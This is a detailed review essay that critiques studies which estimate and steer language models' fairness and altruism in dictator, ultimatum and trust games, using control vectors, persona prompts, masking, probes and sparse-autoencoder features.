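The published standard errors are mostly small, but they could be small even if the choices don't determine the parameters, because a numerical search that starts from the same values each time may keep stopping near the same combination. Cook and colleagues also describe λ as quite small and conclude that the formula, rather than noise, explains most of the behaviour. But the choices can't determine λ either, and a fitted model that splits equally only 42% of the time leaves a lot to chance.

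The choices do show whether β is above or below 0.5, because offers cluster at half when it is above and at zero when it is below. It is above 0.5 for eight of the nine models, while the human average is below 0.5. In this limited sense, Cook and colleagues are right that most of their models act as if they were more averse to inequality than people. This finding adds little to the observation that the models often offer half.

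The estimation method also assumes inequality aversion rather than testing for it. Logarithms exist only for positive numbers, so α can't be negative, which would indicate a preference for the other player to be ahead. OLMo 2's offers averaged slightly more than half, and its choices fit a β of 0.90 and an α of −0.30 exactly as well as the published values. Nunnari and Pozzi interpret a positive β with a negative α as a concern for efficiency, not an aversion to inequality. An experimenter could distinguish the two by varying the price of giving, for instance by having the recipient get three dollars or only 50 cents for each dollar given up.

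### Why a β just above 0.5 matters

The estimate for Gemma-7B, an older and smaller Google model, is just above the same threshold. Corazzini and colleagues put its β at 0.542, so giving away a dollar is worth only about 8 cents more to the model than keeping it. If the true value were about 0.05 lower, the predicted gift would fall from half to nothing.

A proposer with a β below 0.5 who knew that Gemma-7B accepts almost any positive offer would offer the smallest possible amount. Yet when Corazzini and colleagues gave the players male or female names, the model's offers averaged 46% to 48%. By the formula, its β is then above 0.5, unless the model predicted that low offers would be rejected. The offers don't determine how far above 0.5 it is, because every β between 0.5 and 1 predicts the same even split. The figure of 0.542 is therefore best read as meaning only that Gemma-7B offers about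 half.

Gemma 3 offered nothing in Cook and colleagues' dictator game, which implies that its β is below 0.5. The two models played different games, and only the other model's game let the responder veto an offer, so we can't tell whether the difference in their results comes from the models or from the veto.

### Building and applying the control vectors

Cook and colleagues built their control vectors from pairs of prompts that differed by only a few words. One prompt in a typical pair began "You are a rationally optimizing agent" and the other "You are a fair and equitable agent". Both continued with the same text about a currency trader deciding how large a discount to offer a buyer. Other pairs used synonyms, and some put the contrasting words in the user's message instead of the system prompt. The researchers chose the trading text because the models gave similar and usually selfish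 answers to it.

Cook and colleagues refer to *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (Cook and Kazinnik, 2025) for the method. Cook and Kazinnik had used it to reduce the gap between the interest rates that models proposed for Black and white loan applicants. They recorded a model's state at each layer for both texts in a pair and subtracted one state from the other. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the main direction of variation in a set of vectors, to the differences from many pairs. They multiplied the resulting vector by a coefficient and added it at every layer. In the dictator game, a positive coefficient should push the model toward self-interest and a negative one toward fairness.

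This design is cleaner than Ma's because both sides of the contrast use the same game text, which largely cancels out. The remaining difference reflects everything the model associates with "rationally optimizing" as opposed to "fair and equitable", which could include the style of an economics textbook or the role of an obedient assistant told to be fair.

Cook and colleagues applied the vectors to Phi 4, Mistral Small 3.2, Gemma 3 and OLMo 2, sampling about 100 answers at each coefficient. In the ordinary dictator game, positive coefficients generally moved offers toward zero and negative ones moved them toward half. Even Gemma 3, which gave nothing without steering, moved toward equal offers at extreme coefficients. A second set of charts shows only slight shifts. The caption labels these charts as the ordinary game, but the text explains them as results from the trading version, where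 most offers were already close to zero.

The size of these effects is hard to judge. Cook and colleagues plot distributions without giving the average offer or the share of equal splits at each coefficient, and they didn't re-estimate α and β for the steered models. When the models answered deterministically, the offers fluctuated so much that Cook and colleagues smoothed the curves to make them readable.

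The most informative result is that a vector built from prompts about currency trading changed how models divided a pot of money. The vector therefore can't consist only of trading vocabulary. But adding the sentence "You are a rationally optimizing agent" to the dictator prompt would probably also change the offer. Cook and colleagues don't compare their vectors with that sentence, or with random vectors of the same length, so we don't know whether steering does anything that the original instruction wouldn't.

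Negative coefficients moved offers toward half, and Cook and colleagues don't describe offers going well past it. If the direction represented pure generosity, we might expect strong enough steering to push offers well past half, so this is slight evidence against generosity. But we can't tell whether the offers reflect a fairness motive or a habit of answering "half", because the players always started out equal.

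Steering was less reliable in a job-search task, in which the model could accept a wage permanently or collect unemployment benefit while waiting for a better offer. Cook and colleagues estimated each model's patience from these choices and built vectors for patience and for risk tolerance. The risk vector changed Phi 4's estimated patience across a wide range but had no effect on Gemma 3 at any coefficient. Cook and colleagues suggest that the task's complexity may be the reason, or that some preferences are spread too widely through a model for one vector to capture.

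### Personas and masks

Cook and colleagues conclude that persona prompts steer models less effectively than control vectors. They took 60 fictional people from a dataset published by NVIDIA and had each model play about 25,000 games in these roles. Differences between personas explained about 65% of the variation in Gemma 3's offers but only 1% to 6% for the other models. When playing "Kathleen", an accountant, Mistral Small 3.1 still offered 45% but justified it in professional language. This suggests that a model can adopt a persona's way of speaking without changing how much it offers.

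The personas aren't directly comparable with the vectors, though, because they described a person's age, job, home town and character, while the vectors came from direct instructions to be rational or fair. A persona like Kathleen's includes little that would lead the model to keep more money. A persona who cares only about money would be a better comparison.

The other intervention was "masking", which means describing the dictator game as a different situation with the same monetary structure. In one mask, the user has yen left over from a trip and can sell them to an acquaintance at a discount or exchange them at full value. The discount takes the place of the gift. Other masks concern a landlord who can lower a tenant's rent. The regressions give these offers as percentages, without a requested explanation and before any adjustment for the size of the pot:

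| Model | Dictator game with the user | Yen sale | Yen sale, first-person version | Two rent versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 51 | 39 | 15 | 22 and 6 |
| Phi 4 | 54 | 53 | 37 | 16 and 6 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 36 | 16 | 31 | 23 and 23 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 34 | 13 | 24 | 26 and 28 |
| Gemma 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 13 and 12 |

Both Llama 4 models fell to zero in the yen and currency-trading versions. Masking moved most models toward keeping more, sometimes by a lot, and Cook and colleagues found it more effective than personas. But the effect varied considerably. Phi 4 still recommended a 53% discount in the main yen version, and Gemma 3 became more generous when the subject was rent. Cook and colleagues also arrived at the masks by trial and error and could not adjust the masks' strength, so they turned to control vectors.

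One explanation is that the models prefer fairness only between people. Someone who would share a windfall with a stranger may see no reason to give a bank a discount. Cook and colleagues favour something like this, since they designed the masks to increase social distance. But they also ran the yen sale with a best friend as the buyer instead of an acquaintance, which made no detectable difference in any of the five models. If the models' giving depended on their relationship to the recipient, the friend should have received more.

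A verbal habit may explain the results better. Words such as "pot" and "divide" may prompt the answer "half", while a question about rent prompts a typical rent reduction. That would explain why Gemma 3 offered nothing in the dictator game but 12% or 13% off the rent. Cook and colleagues also read the models' reasoning and found that masking worked at least partly by steering the models away from what they had learned of the research on dictator and ultimatum games, which also suggests a verbal habit.

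The masks also change who owns the money. Nobody has earned the pot in the dictator game, whereas the traveller already owns the yen and the landlord is entitled to the rent. Ownership matters to people too. In a classroom experiment, *Mine, Ours or Yours?* found that dictators gave 52% on average when the instructions made the task seem like distributing money, compared with 35% when it seemed like an act of generosity. A model that took ownership into account could therefore have a real fairness motive and still offer no discount on the yen. To distinguish such a motive from a verbal habit, an experimenter would need a mask that removes the familiar words but leaves the money unowned, and none of these masks does both.

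## Sun and Zhang: an altruism vector and the gap between words and choices

Cook and colleagues showed that a vector built from prompts about currency trading could change how models divide a pot of money, but a discount on currency is already a small division of money. In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) built an altruism vector from material less like the task, moral dilemmas that contain no games. They then used the vector to read and steer Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen 2.5-7B in six economic games. They also asked the model to justify each decision, so they could compare its explanations with the amounts it gave.

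### Building the vector from moral dilemmas

Sun and Zhang first described altruistic responses as ones that emphasise benefits to other people, often to the speaker's disadvantage, with nothing expected in return. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 50 dilemmas on subjects such as charitable giving, helping coworkers and volunteering time. Sun and Zhang collected answers for all 500 combinations of these dilemmas with ten prefixes, which are instructions placed before the question. Five of the prefixes were altruistic and five were not.

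OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini rated each answer from 0 to 100 for altruism. Sun and Zhang kept a pair of answers only if the altruistic one scored at least 50 and the other below 50. They ran Qwen over each finished answer, averaged the activations across the answer's tokens, and took the mean difference between the altruistic answers and the others. They computed this difference at every layer but steered at layer 20 of 28, where the effects were stable and easy to interpret.

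Sun and Zhang averaged over whole answers, so the two sides of their contrast differ in far more than an instruction, and their vector may include the vocabulary and tone of altruistic advice. Zhang and colleagues, by comparison, gave Llama prompts that differ only in the word "generous" or "selfish". Sun and Zhang's prefixes are also mostly instructions about what to emphasise or recommend, which a model can follow by changing its advice without giving up anything of its own.

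The non-altruistic side is only partly selfish. One of its prefixes asks for answers about reciprocity and fair exchange, and says that people should help when both sides benefit. Adding the vector therefore pushes the model away from one ordinary meaning of fairness, so the vector is more likely to represent generosity than a fairness motive.

### Reading altruism in the games

Qwen plays Agent 1 in every game. It has 100 dollars to divide in the dictator and ultimatum games. In the Trust Game, it can send some of its 100 dollars to Agent 2, who receives three times that amount and decides how much to return. In the Apology Game, it has caused Agent 2 to lose 100 dollars and can transfer up to 100 dollars in compensation. The other two games are the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player cooperates or defects, and an overfishing game, in which the shared stock collapses if the players'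 combined catch exceeds 100.

Before steering the model, Sun and Zhang tested whether the vector could measure altruism. They sampled Qwen's responses with altruistic prefixes, selfish prefixes and no prefix, then projected the activations onto the vector. Altruistic prefixes raised both the projection and the judge's rating, and games in which they produced higher ratings also tended to produce larger projections. The vector evidently captures something common to advice about volunteering and decisions about money.

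The test is less demanding than it looks, though. The prefixes appear to be the same ten that produced the vector, and a response's activations depend on all the text before it, so the projection may partly reflect the prefix's instruction. A stronger test would use only responses without a prefix and check whether the model also gives more money in those with larger projections.

Responses with selfish prefixes looked much like those with no prefix. Sun and Zhang suggest that Qwen may be self-interested by default, since its answers without a prefix had low ratings and negative projections. Alternatively, the vector may capture altruism but not its opposite.

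The negative projections are weak evidence of selfishness. The vector is a difference between two averages, so a projection of zero doesn't mark the boundary between altruistic and selfish answers. Altruistic answers could average −1 and selfish ones −3, for example. Qwen's choices are better evidence, because it gave only 15 dollars on average in the unsteered dictator game, about half the human average and a third of what Llama gave in Zhang and colleagues' version.

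### Steering the amount

Sun and Zhang then added the vector during generation, with coefficients from −5 to 5. A coefficient of 3 raised the average dictator gift from $15 to $55, slightly more than an even split. Ultimatum offers and compensation in the Apology Game rose too. The judge's ratings rose fastest in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but mainly because the model has only two choices there. The judge rates defection as unaltruistic, so the average rises as cooperation becomes more common.

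Steering away from altruism had much less effect. Choices became slightly more selfish as the coefficient fell to −2, but offers in the dictator and ultimatum games went back up under stronger negative steering.

Sun and Zhang think altruism and selfishness may lie on different axes. Removing altruism would then leave the model no more selfish, much as turning off the heating doesn't switch on the air conditioning. This is plausible, but it fits awkwardly with how they built the vector. Let A, S and B be the average activations with altruistic prefixes, selfish prefixes and no prefix. The vector is:

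A − S = (A − B) − (S − B)

Subtracting the vector removes the altruistic shift, A − B, and also adds the selfish shift, S − B, even if the two shifts point along different axes. Negative steering would add little selfishness only if the selfish shift were small, meaning that selfish prefixes barely changed the activations. The readings from the games suggest that it may be small. But we would also expect a small selfish shift if Qwen was already playing selfishly, and that explanation doesn't need a second axis.

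Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONA*, used a similar method to build separate vectors for "compassionate" and "self-interested" behaviour. They found that vectors for opposing traits point in strongly opposed directions, which is evidence against the traits lying on separate axes. Yet steering toward self-interest at a coefficient of 2 raised the judge's score only from 7.7 to 20.8 out of 100. The low starting point can't fully explain this, because the same coefficient raised the score for "careless" from 2.8 to 96.2. Feng and colleagues attribute the small effect to safety training. That explanation is doubtful for Sun and Zhang's games, since Qwen kept 85 of its 100 dollars without any encouragement.

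The angle between two vectors is also a poor guide to their effects. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how steering each of two behaviours affects the other. Where both effects were statistically significant, they had opposite signs in 18% to 26% of pairs, depending on the model. In Gemma-3-4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. So the opposed directions that Feng and colleagues found don't rule out Sun and Zhang's explanation.

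### A floor, and damage beyond it

A single axis could produce the weak negative effect, because a player who already gives 15 dollars can't give much less. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, found that the probability of an answer matching a persona follows an S-shaped curve as the steering coefficient changes, steep in the middle and flatter where the probability is near zero or one.

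Suppose dictator gifts followed a logistic curve of this kind between 0 and 100 dollars. A curve that passes through 15 dollars at a coefficient of 0 and 55 at a coefficient of 3 gives the following:

| Steering coefficient | Gift in dollars |
|---|---|
| −3 | 2.50 |
| −2 | 4.60 |
| 0 | 15 |
| 3 | 55 |

The same amount of steering adds 40 dollars in one direction and removes only 12.50 in the other. This is just an illustration, because Bigelow and colleagues fitted their curve to yes-or-no answers, but it shows that the asymmetry doesn't require two axes. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) describes a similar limit at the top of the scale, where steering barely increases traits that a model already shows strongly.

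But an S-shaped curve never turns back up, so the floor can't explain why offers rose at coefficients below −2. Another explanation is that strong steering damages the model. In Llama-3.1-8B, Bigelow and colleagues found the S-shaped pattern for coefficients between −3 and 3 with some personas, but only between −1.5 and 1.5 with others. They suggest that stronger steering pushes activations outside the region where the model represents the property in a regular way.

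Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, studied the effect of steering strength mathematically and in eleven models. As steering gets stronger, the probability of most candidate words rises to a peak and then falls. When the coefficient is very large, the steering vector outweighs what the model has computed from the prompt. The next-word probabilities then no longer depend on the prompt, so the model can't respond to the rules of a game.

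Sun and Zhang saw milder signs of damage at large coefficients in either direction. Responses became less varied, the stated reasoning sometimes didn't match the final choice, and the model occasionally switched between English and Chinese. They therefore focus most of their analysis on coefficients from −3 to 3.

Damage from steering could raise the average gift without making the model generous. If negative steering cut normal gifts to 5 dollars, but a quarter of the responses contained arbitrary numbers that averaged 50, the overall average would be about 16 dollars, slightly more than the unsteered model gives. The spread of gifts at each negative coefficient would help test this, since arbitrary numbers in some responses would look quite different from a small increase across all of them.

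The same concern applies to the positive side. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) steered the instruction-tuned version of Qwen 2.5-7B, mostly at layer 20, and also used GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. Coherence fell whether they induced or suppressed a trait, but it fell sooner and more steeply when they induced one. Standard tests often failed to detect the problem. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, changed by no more than 0.5% for all but one trait, even at steering strengths where the text had already become incoherent.

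So it would be inconsistent to dismiss the results at −3 as damage and accept those at 3 without question. The result at 3 looks more reliable, though, because arbitrary numbers averaging 50 couldn't raise the gift to 55 on their own. Izawa and colleagues also induced traits such as evil and chronic helplessness, which may disrupt the model more than altruism does.

The rebound might have a cause other than damage. In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) report that vectors built from mean differences move behaviour the wrong way on many inputs, and Qwen2.5-7B was among the models they tested. A floor seems the simplest explanation for the weak negative effect, and damage is still a likely but unproven cause of the rebound.

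### The language of the explanations

Steering also changed how Qwen justified its choices. With negative coefficients, it wrote about maximising its payoff and the lack of future consequences, and concluded that it should keep as much as possible. With positive ones, it emphasised empathy and making a difference to the other player. Sun and Zhang counted how often three words appeared per response:

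| Word | Game | Coefficient −3 | Coefficient 0 | Coefficient 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "utility" | Dictator | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| "payoff" | Apology | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.06 |
| "kind" | Not specified | 0 | 0.02 | 1.1 |

None of these words appears in the ten prefixes, so the model wasn't just repeating its instructions. "Utility" and "payoff" are also unusual words for advice about helping a coworker. The vector seems to shift the model toward a general approach to situations, which then appears in its output in words that suit the game.

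The word counts also show that negative steering works well on language. "Utility" became more than seven times as common at −3, even though dictator offers were already rising again at that coefficient, so the model sounded more like a textbook egoist without acting like one. This is some evidence against the idea of separate axes, at least for vocabulary, because subtracting the altruism vector does bring out the language of self-interest.

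Sun and Zhang conclude that the vector affects moral reasoning as well as numbers. But the word counts can't show whether the reasoning leads to the choice. A steered model might write about kindness and then pick an amount that suits what it has written, or the vector might change the amount and the explanation separately. An experimenter could test this by having the steered model give only a number, as Zhang and colleagues did with Llama.

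### More altruistic words than transfers

In the Apology Game, the judge's altruism ratings tripled as the coefficient rose from 0 to 5, while the amount transferred rose by only 50%. Sun and Zhang cite this as a case of rhetoric changing more than behaviour.

The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because a coefficient of 5 is outside the range that Sun and Zhang trust and the two percentages measure different things. Transfers can't exceed 100 dollars, so an amount that rose by half must have started at no more than about 67 dollars. If the unsteered model offered 60 dollars, for example, it couldn't have tripled its offer.

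The judge may also have had good reason to rate similar payments differently. Compensating someone for a loss can be a calculated repayment or an act of concern, so a payment justified by "payoff" may deserve a lower altruism rating than the same payment justified by kindness. Still, the result shows that ratings are a poor substitute for recording how much money was given.

### More forgiving words, less forgiving choices

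Sun and Zhang found a sharper divergence with a second vector, for forgiveness, which they built in the same way. The positive prefixes encouraged second chances and restoring trust, while the negative ones encouraged accountability and caution about people who had broken trust. They then tested the vector in eight scenarios, using coefficients from −3 to 3.

Positive steering raised the judge's forgiveness ratings in every game, but it made the model's choices less forgiving in the Trust Game, a costly punishment game, and a game about choosing a partner. Negative steering again had inconsistent effects, and even raised the ratings in some versions of a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

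The Trust Game scenarios show how this can happen. Agent 2 had previously returned nothing, and in one version had apologised. Without steering, Qwen's responses tended to express sympathy for Agent 2's difficulties and focus on the possible gains from investing. With strong forgiveness steering, its responses discussed rebuilding confidence and recommended a cautious initial investment of around 30 dollars. The judge rated these responses as highly forgiving, though Qwen was sending less money than it did without steering.

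The amount sent is an imperfect measure of forgiveness here, because a player can also send money to make more. If Agent 2 returned half of the tripled amount, Qwen would end up with 150 dollars by sending all 100, but only 115 by sending 30 (the 70 it kept plus 45 returned). A vector that shifts Qwen's focus from profit to repairing the relationship could therefore reduce the amount sent. Sending 30 dollars to someone who kept everything last time is arguably still forgiving.

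The way Sun and Zhang built the vector may have contributed to the gap between words and choices. Advice about restoring trust after a betrayal often recommends small steps, so the vector could encode that caution along with the language of forgiveness.

The costly punishment game doesn't have this investment motive. Each player receives 25 dollars from a shared pool, but Agent 2 takes another 15. Agent 1 can then pay 5 dollars to make Agent 2 lose 15. A more forgiving player should leave Agent 2 alone, so a shift toward punishment contradicts the model's rhetoric more directly than a small transfer in the Trust Game does. But a concern for equality can favour punishment, because it leaves the players with 20 and 25 dollars instead of 25 and 40.

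### Expectations of other players

Sun and Zhang also built vectors for what the model expects of others. One set of prefixes told it to assume that people are generous, and another that they are selfish. Sun and Zhang made a similar pair for forgiveness. They then reversed the games, so that Qwen had to predict, for example, how much Agent 2 would give it or whether Agent 2 would forgive something Qwen had done.

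The expectation vectors changed these predictions more than the original altruism and forgiveness vectors did, and more consistently in the intended direction. Sun and Zhang conclude that the model represents its own behaviour and its expectations of others in partly distinct ways.

This matters most in the ultimatum and trust games, where the best choice depends on what the other player will do. The best choice in the dictator game doesn't depend on the other player's actions, so the increase from 15 to 55 dollars is unlikely to reflect a change in what Qwen expected Agent 2 to do.

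But the evidence for separate representations is incomplete. The comparison covers only predictions, so it doesn't show whether an expectation vector would also change how much the model itself gives. Sun and Zhang also compared the vectors at equal coefficients, without matching their strength as Sadeghi and Becker did.

### One small model and one judge

All these results come from one model with about 7 billion parameters playing mostly one-shot, anonymous games. Sun and Zhang acknowledge that the effects may differ in other models or at other sizes. Like Cook and colleagues, they don't compare their vector with random vectors.

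Sun and Zhang also recognise a risk of circularity. GPT-4.1-mini selected the responses that defined the altruism vector, and it later rated the steered responses for altruism. If it mistakes warm language for altruism, the vector will encode warm language and the steered responses will score well for using it. The risk is much smaller for the dollar amounts, because the judge only had to extract a number from each response.

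A second judge might not help much. Zeng and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini and gpt-oss-20b score the same steered responses from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the ratings followed similar patterns. They compared the judges on evil, hallucination and sycophancy, but not altruism. Two judges could agree closely because both give higher scores to kind words, even if neither score reflects how much money the model gave.

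## Fan and colleagues: probing and steering responses to unequal offers

Most of the experiments so far concern a player who decides how much to give. In *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*, Fan and colleagues (2026) made Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct the responder in an ultimatum game. They also tested it on a lottery and creative tasks, to compare ways of controlling the simulated people that social scientists use. The ultimatum game matters here because a responder can refuse an unfair split, but only by giving up money.

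### The offers and the agents

Fan and colleagues told the model in a prompt that a proposer had received 100 tokens with real monetary value and had offered the model some of them. They varied the offer from 10 to 90 tokens in steps of 5, and 40 simulated agents answered "Accept" or "Reject" at each step.

These agents are all the same model. In the unsteered condition they have a neutral persona and differ only in an identification number, so the share that accepts an offer mostly reflects randomness in how the model picks its words. We can therefore infer from forty acceptances that the model is very likely to accept, but we can't infer anything about variation between people.

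The main outcome is the acceptance threshold, the offer that half of the agents accept. Without any intervention, the agents began to accept once the offer exceeded about 30 tokens. In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, a responder rejects any share below α / (1 + 2α), where α measures aversion to being behind. A threshold of 30 therefore implies an α of 0.75. The human average of 0.467 from Nunnari and Pozzi's meta-analysis would give a threshold of about 24. If the formula applies to Llama at all, Llama is a slightly stricter responder than the average person.

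### Moving the threshold

Fan and colleagues compared three interventions. The first was a one-line persona prompt that told the model to be altruistic.

The second boosted a single feature, labelled "Altruistic and selfless behavior or intentions", at layer 50 of the model's 80. Fan and colleagues set the boost to 0.5, on a scale from −1 to 1. The feature comes from a sparse autoencoder introduced in *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B*, by the interpretability company Goodfire. Goodfire trained the autoencoder on chat data, and Anthropic's Claude wrote labels for its 65,536 features.

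The third used a logistic-regression probe at layer 48, trained to predict whether the model would accept an offer. Fan and colleagues added the probe's weights as a steering vector to the activations of the last fifth of the tokens.

They also tried stronger forms of prompting. In one, the model first read six worked examples of responders reasoning about an offer, and the share of examples that ended in acceptance varied from none to all. The thresholds were as follows, with the α that each implies:

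| Condition | Threshold in tokens | Implied α |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | about 30 | 0.75 |
| Altruistic persona | 10 or lower | at most 0.125 |
| Six examples, all accepting | about 10 | 0.125 |
| Six examples, all rejecting | about 40 | 2 |
| Probe direction | targets from 30 to 60 | 0.75 or more; no value fits 50 or above |

Fan and colleagues plot an acceptance curve for the boosted feature but do not state a threshold. They describe the results as similar to those in the lottery, where the persona changed choices more than the feature did.

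After six worked examples that all ended in rejection, the model still accepted offers above about 40, so it must have taken the size of the offer into account rather than just copying a word from the examples. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that strong prompting is a competitive alternative to steering in this game. They base their case for steering more on the lottery, where worked examples barely made the model more willing to gamble and small changes to a persona's wording had abrupt effects.

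Ranking the methods would be hard to justify. The persona lowered the threshold to the lowest offer in the experiment, so the experiment could not have shown another method lowering it further. The probe's targets lie at or above the unsteered threshold, so Fan and colleagues mostly used it to make the model reject more offers, while the persona and the feature were meant to make it accept more.

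### What an acceptance means

To train the probe, Fan and colleagues labelled accepted offers "high altruism" and rejected ones "low altruism". These labels make some sense, since a responder who cared about the proposer would accept 10 tokens and let the proposer keep 90, rather than reject the offer and leave the proposer with nothing.

But someone who cared only about money would also accept, because 10 tokens are better than none. A generous responder and a self-interested one would both accept every offer in the experiment, so no number of trials can separate the two motives. Economists usually treat rejecting a low offer as a sign of concern for fairness, because the responder gives up 10 tokens to close a gap of 80. *LLM-driven Imitation of Subrational Behavior* (2024) follows that convention. Its self-interested responder learned to accept any split, while its "fair" responder rejected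 unbalanced splits, and the proposer who played against the "fair" responder ended up offering about half.

By that standard, the probe's labels are backwards as a measure of a fairness motive. A model that avoided inequality would reject an offer of 10 tokens and be grouped with a spiteful model as "low altruism", while one that only maximized its own tokens would count as highly altruistic.

Fan and colleagues aren't consistent about this. They write that the unsteered model behaves slightly more altruistically than a perfectly rational person because it starts accepting offers above 30 tokens. But a perfectly rational person in the usual economic sense accepts every offer, so by their own labels the model is less altruistic. Their appendix also describes the altruistic persona as "altruistic/fairness-focused", although the two motives lead to opposite responses to a low offer.

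A small change to the game would separate generosity from self-interest. Suppose the responder received 15 tokens for rejecting an offer of 10. A self-interested responder would reject. A sufficiently generous one would accept, giving up 5 tokens so that the proposer could have 90. A responder who disliked inequality would also reject, so the experimenter would still need low offers without this payment to tell fairness from self-interest.

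### What the probe could learn

The probe was right on 82% of held-out preference trials. Fan and colleagues take this to suggest that the model's activations contain information about preferences that a linear classifier can read. But the offers the model accepts are larger than those it rejects, so a probe could do well by tracking the number in the prompt.

According to the appendix, the prompt depends only on the offer, and the simulated agents differ only in the random seed used to generate the answer. The probe uses the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model generates an answer. All trials with an offer of 30 tokens, for example, therefore have the same activations, apart from tiny numerical differences. The probe has to make the same prediction for all of them, so it can separate acceptances from rejections only by differences in the offer.

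The probe's 82% accuracy is no evidence that it detects anything beyond the size of the offer. If it was trained on the same 17 offers as the other experiments and the model accepted everything above 30, then the model accepted 12 of the 17. Always guessing "Accept" would be right 71% of the time, and a rule based only on the size of the offer would be right almost every time. This comparison is rough, because real choices near the threshold are mixed and the 82% may also cover the lottery.

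The probe could be partly picking up an internal response to unfairness, because unfairness depends on the offer. But the proposer's share, the gap between the players and the number itself also depend on the offer, and with a fixed pot of 100 tokens, they all change together. Varying the pot would separate these factors, since 30 tokens is an even split of 60 but a poor share of 300.

The controls in the appendix don't address this. Fan and colleagues kept the prompts and generation settings the same with and without steering, left the target thresholds out of the prompts, fixed the layer before steering and recorded the random seeds. They report no control with random labels, such as the one in *What are They Thinking?* (2026). The usual version, which shuffles the labels across trials, wouldn't have caught the problem, because a probe that tracked the offer would also drop to chance. A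 better control would give each offer a random label and test the probe on further trials with the same offers. The probe could probably learn those meaningless labels very well, because the test activations would be copies of the training ones.

Another possibility is that the probe detects the word the model is about to write. It reads the activations just before "Accept" or "Reject", when they are likely to contain a prediction of that word. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026), classifiers placed just before a model mentioned a candidate answer often recovered the upcoming word much more accurately than the model's eventual answer, though the opposite was true in an experiment with Qwen3-8B. In the ultimatum game, the two can't be told apart because the next word is the decision. To separate them, an experimenter could have the model answer "A" or "B" and randomise which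 letter means acceptance. A probe for the decision should still work after this change, while a probe for the word "Accept" should fail.

### Steering along the probe

Steering with the probe changes the model's choices, which couldn't happen if the probe only tracked a number the model didn't use. Fan and colleagues picked a target threshold, tried a coarse range of steering strengths, and then narrowed the range until the model's threshold was close to the target. The threshold moved in a fairly orderly way, with smaller gains at extreme strengths. They got similar results with the smaller Qwen-2-7B-Instruct.

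Hitting a target in this way shows that the vector affects acceptance and that the experimenters can search for the right steering strength. Any vector that made "Reject" steadily more likely would pass the same test. Fan and colleagues don't compare their vector with random vectors of equal length, a comparison that can weaken the case for a steering method. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a trained steering method raised its reward during training but did no better than a random direction of the same size on 12 new tasks.

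The upper targets are hard to reconcile with a fairness motive. However large α is, α / (1 + 2α) stays below one half, so a responder who dislikes being behind never rejects an even split. At 55 tokens the responder is 10 ahead, and accepting is worth 55 − 10β (where β is the aversion to being ahead), which is positive for any β in Fehr and Schmidt's range. A model steered to a threshold of 60 would reject offers of 50 and 55, leaving both players with nothing. Greed wouldn't explain that either. A general push toward the word "Reject" would, although Fan and colleagues don't report how closely the model met the highest targets in this game.

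During steering, accepted offers also scored higher on the probe than rejected ones at every target, which Fan and colleagues take as confirmation that the direction captures genuine variation in preferences. But they calculated the post-steering scores from the prompt and response together. If the comparison uses those scores, the probe's input included the word "Accept" or "Reject". If it uses scores from the prompt alone, accepted offers would score higher simply because they are larger.

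In this check, the average probe score in the ultimatum game rose with the target threshold. It should have fallen, because acceptance is the probe's positive class and steering toward a higher threshold should produce fewer acceptances. The lottery scores did move as the labels predict. Perhaps pushing the model toward "high altruism" made it reject more often, or perhaps the trials at higher targets included larger offers. Neither explanation would support calling the direction altruism, and Fan and colleagues don't discuss the discrepancy.

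### The altruism feature in ordinary play

The autoencoder also let Fan and colleagues list the features that were most active while the model played. The same three features led the list without an intervention and with the altruistic persona. Their labels concern economic trade-offs in social contexts, cooperation and competition in game theory, and the language of offers and counteroffers. The feature for altruistic and selfless behaviour wasn't among the ten most active in unsteered play, but it ranked first when the researchers boosted it.

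That rise is closer to a check that the steering was applied, since a feature turned up by hand will naturally rank high, though Fan and colleagues see it as confirmation that steering changes the mechanism behind the agents' behaviour. The persona is more informative because it lowered the threshold to 10 tokens or less, yet the most active features under it resembled those of unsteered play more than those of steered play. This suggests that the model can become much more accepting without relying heavily on the altruism feature.

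A feature outside the top ten may still be active, and even a weakly active feature can influence a choice. The ranking also favours features that respond to the prompt's subject, here a bargaining experiment. The altruism feature's absence from the list therefore doesn't rule it out as a cause, but the list gives no reason to think that this feature normally decides whether the model accepts.

Boosting a feature can change a model's behaviour even if the feature doesn't normally cause that behaviour. One reason is that the words a feature promotes can be quite different from the texts that activate it. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured both properties in features from two Gemma 2 models and found that few features scored high on both. Features that detected patterns in the input were mostly in early layers, while those that promoted particular output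 words were mostly in late ones. When they discarded features with little effect on the output, steering worked two to three times as well. A feature that responds to stories of self-sacrifice might thus promote agreeable words, such as "Accept", when boosted.

Fan and colleagues chose their feature by its label and a few example texts, whereas Zhang and colleagues selected features whose activity differed between generous and selfish prompts in the game. Labels are a fairly weak guide to what steering will do. Goodfire noted that it hadn't verified that its fine-grained behaviour features have distinct effects. *Do No Harm*, a LessWrong post about steering the same model on moral questions, reports little correlation between the labels and the results. One feature labelled as fairness might shift the answers a lot in one direction, while another with a similar label might barely change them.

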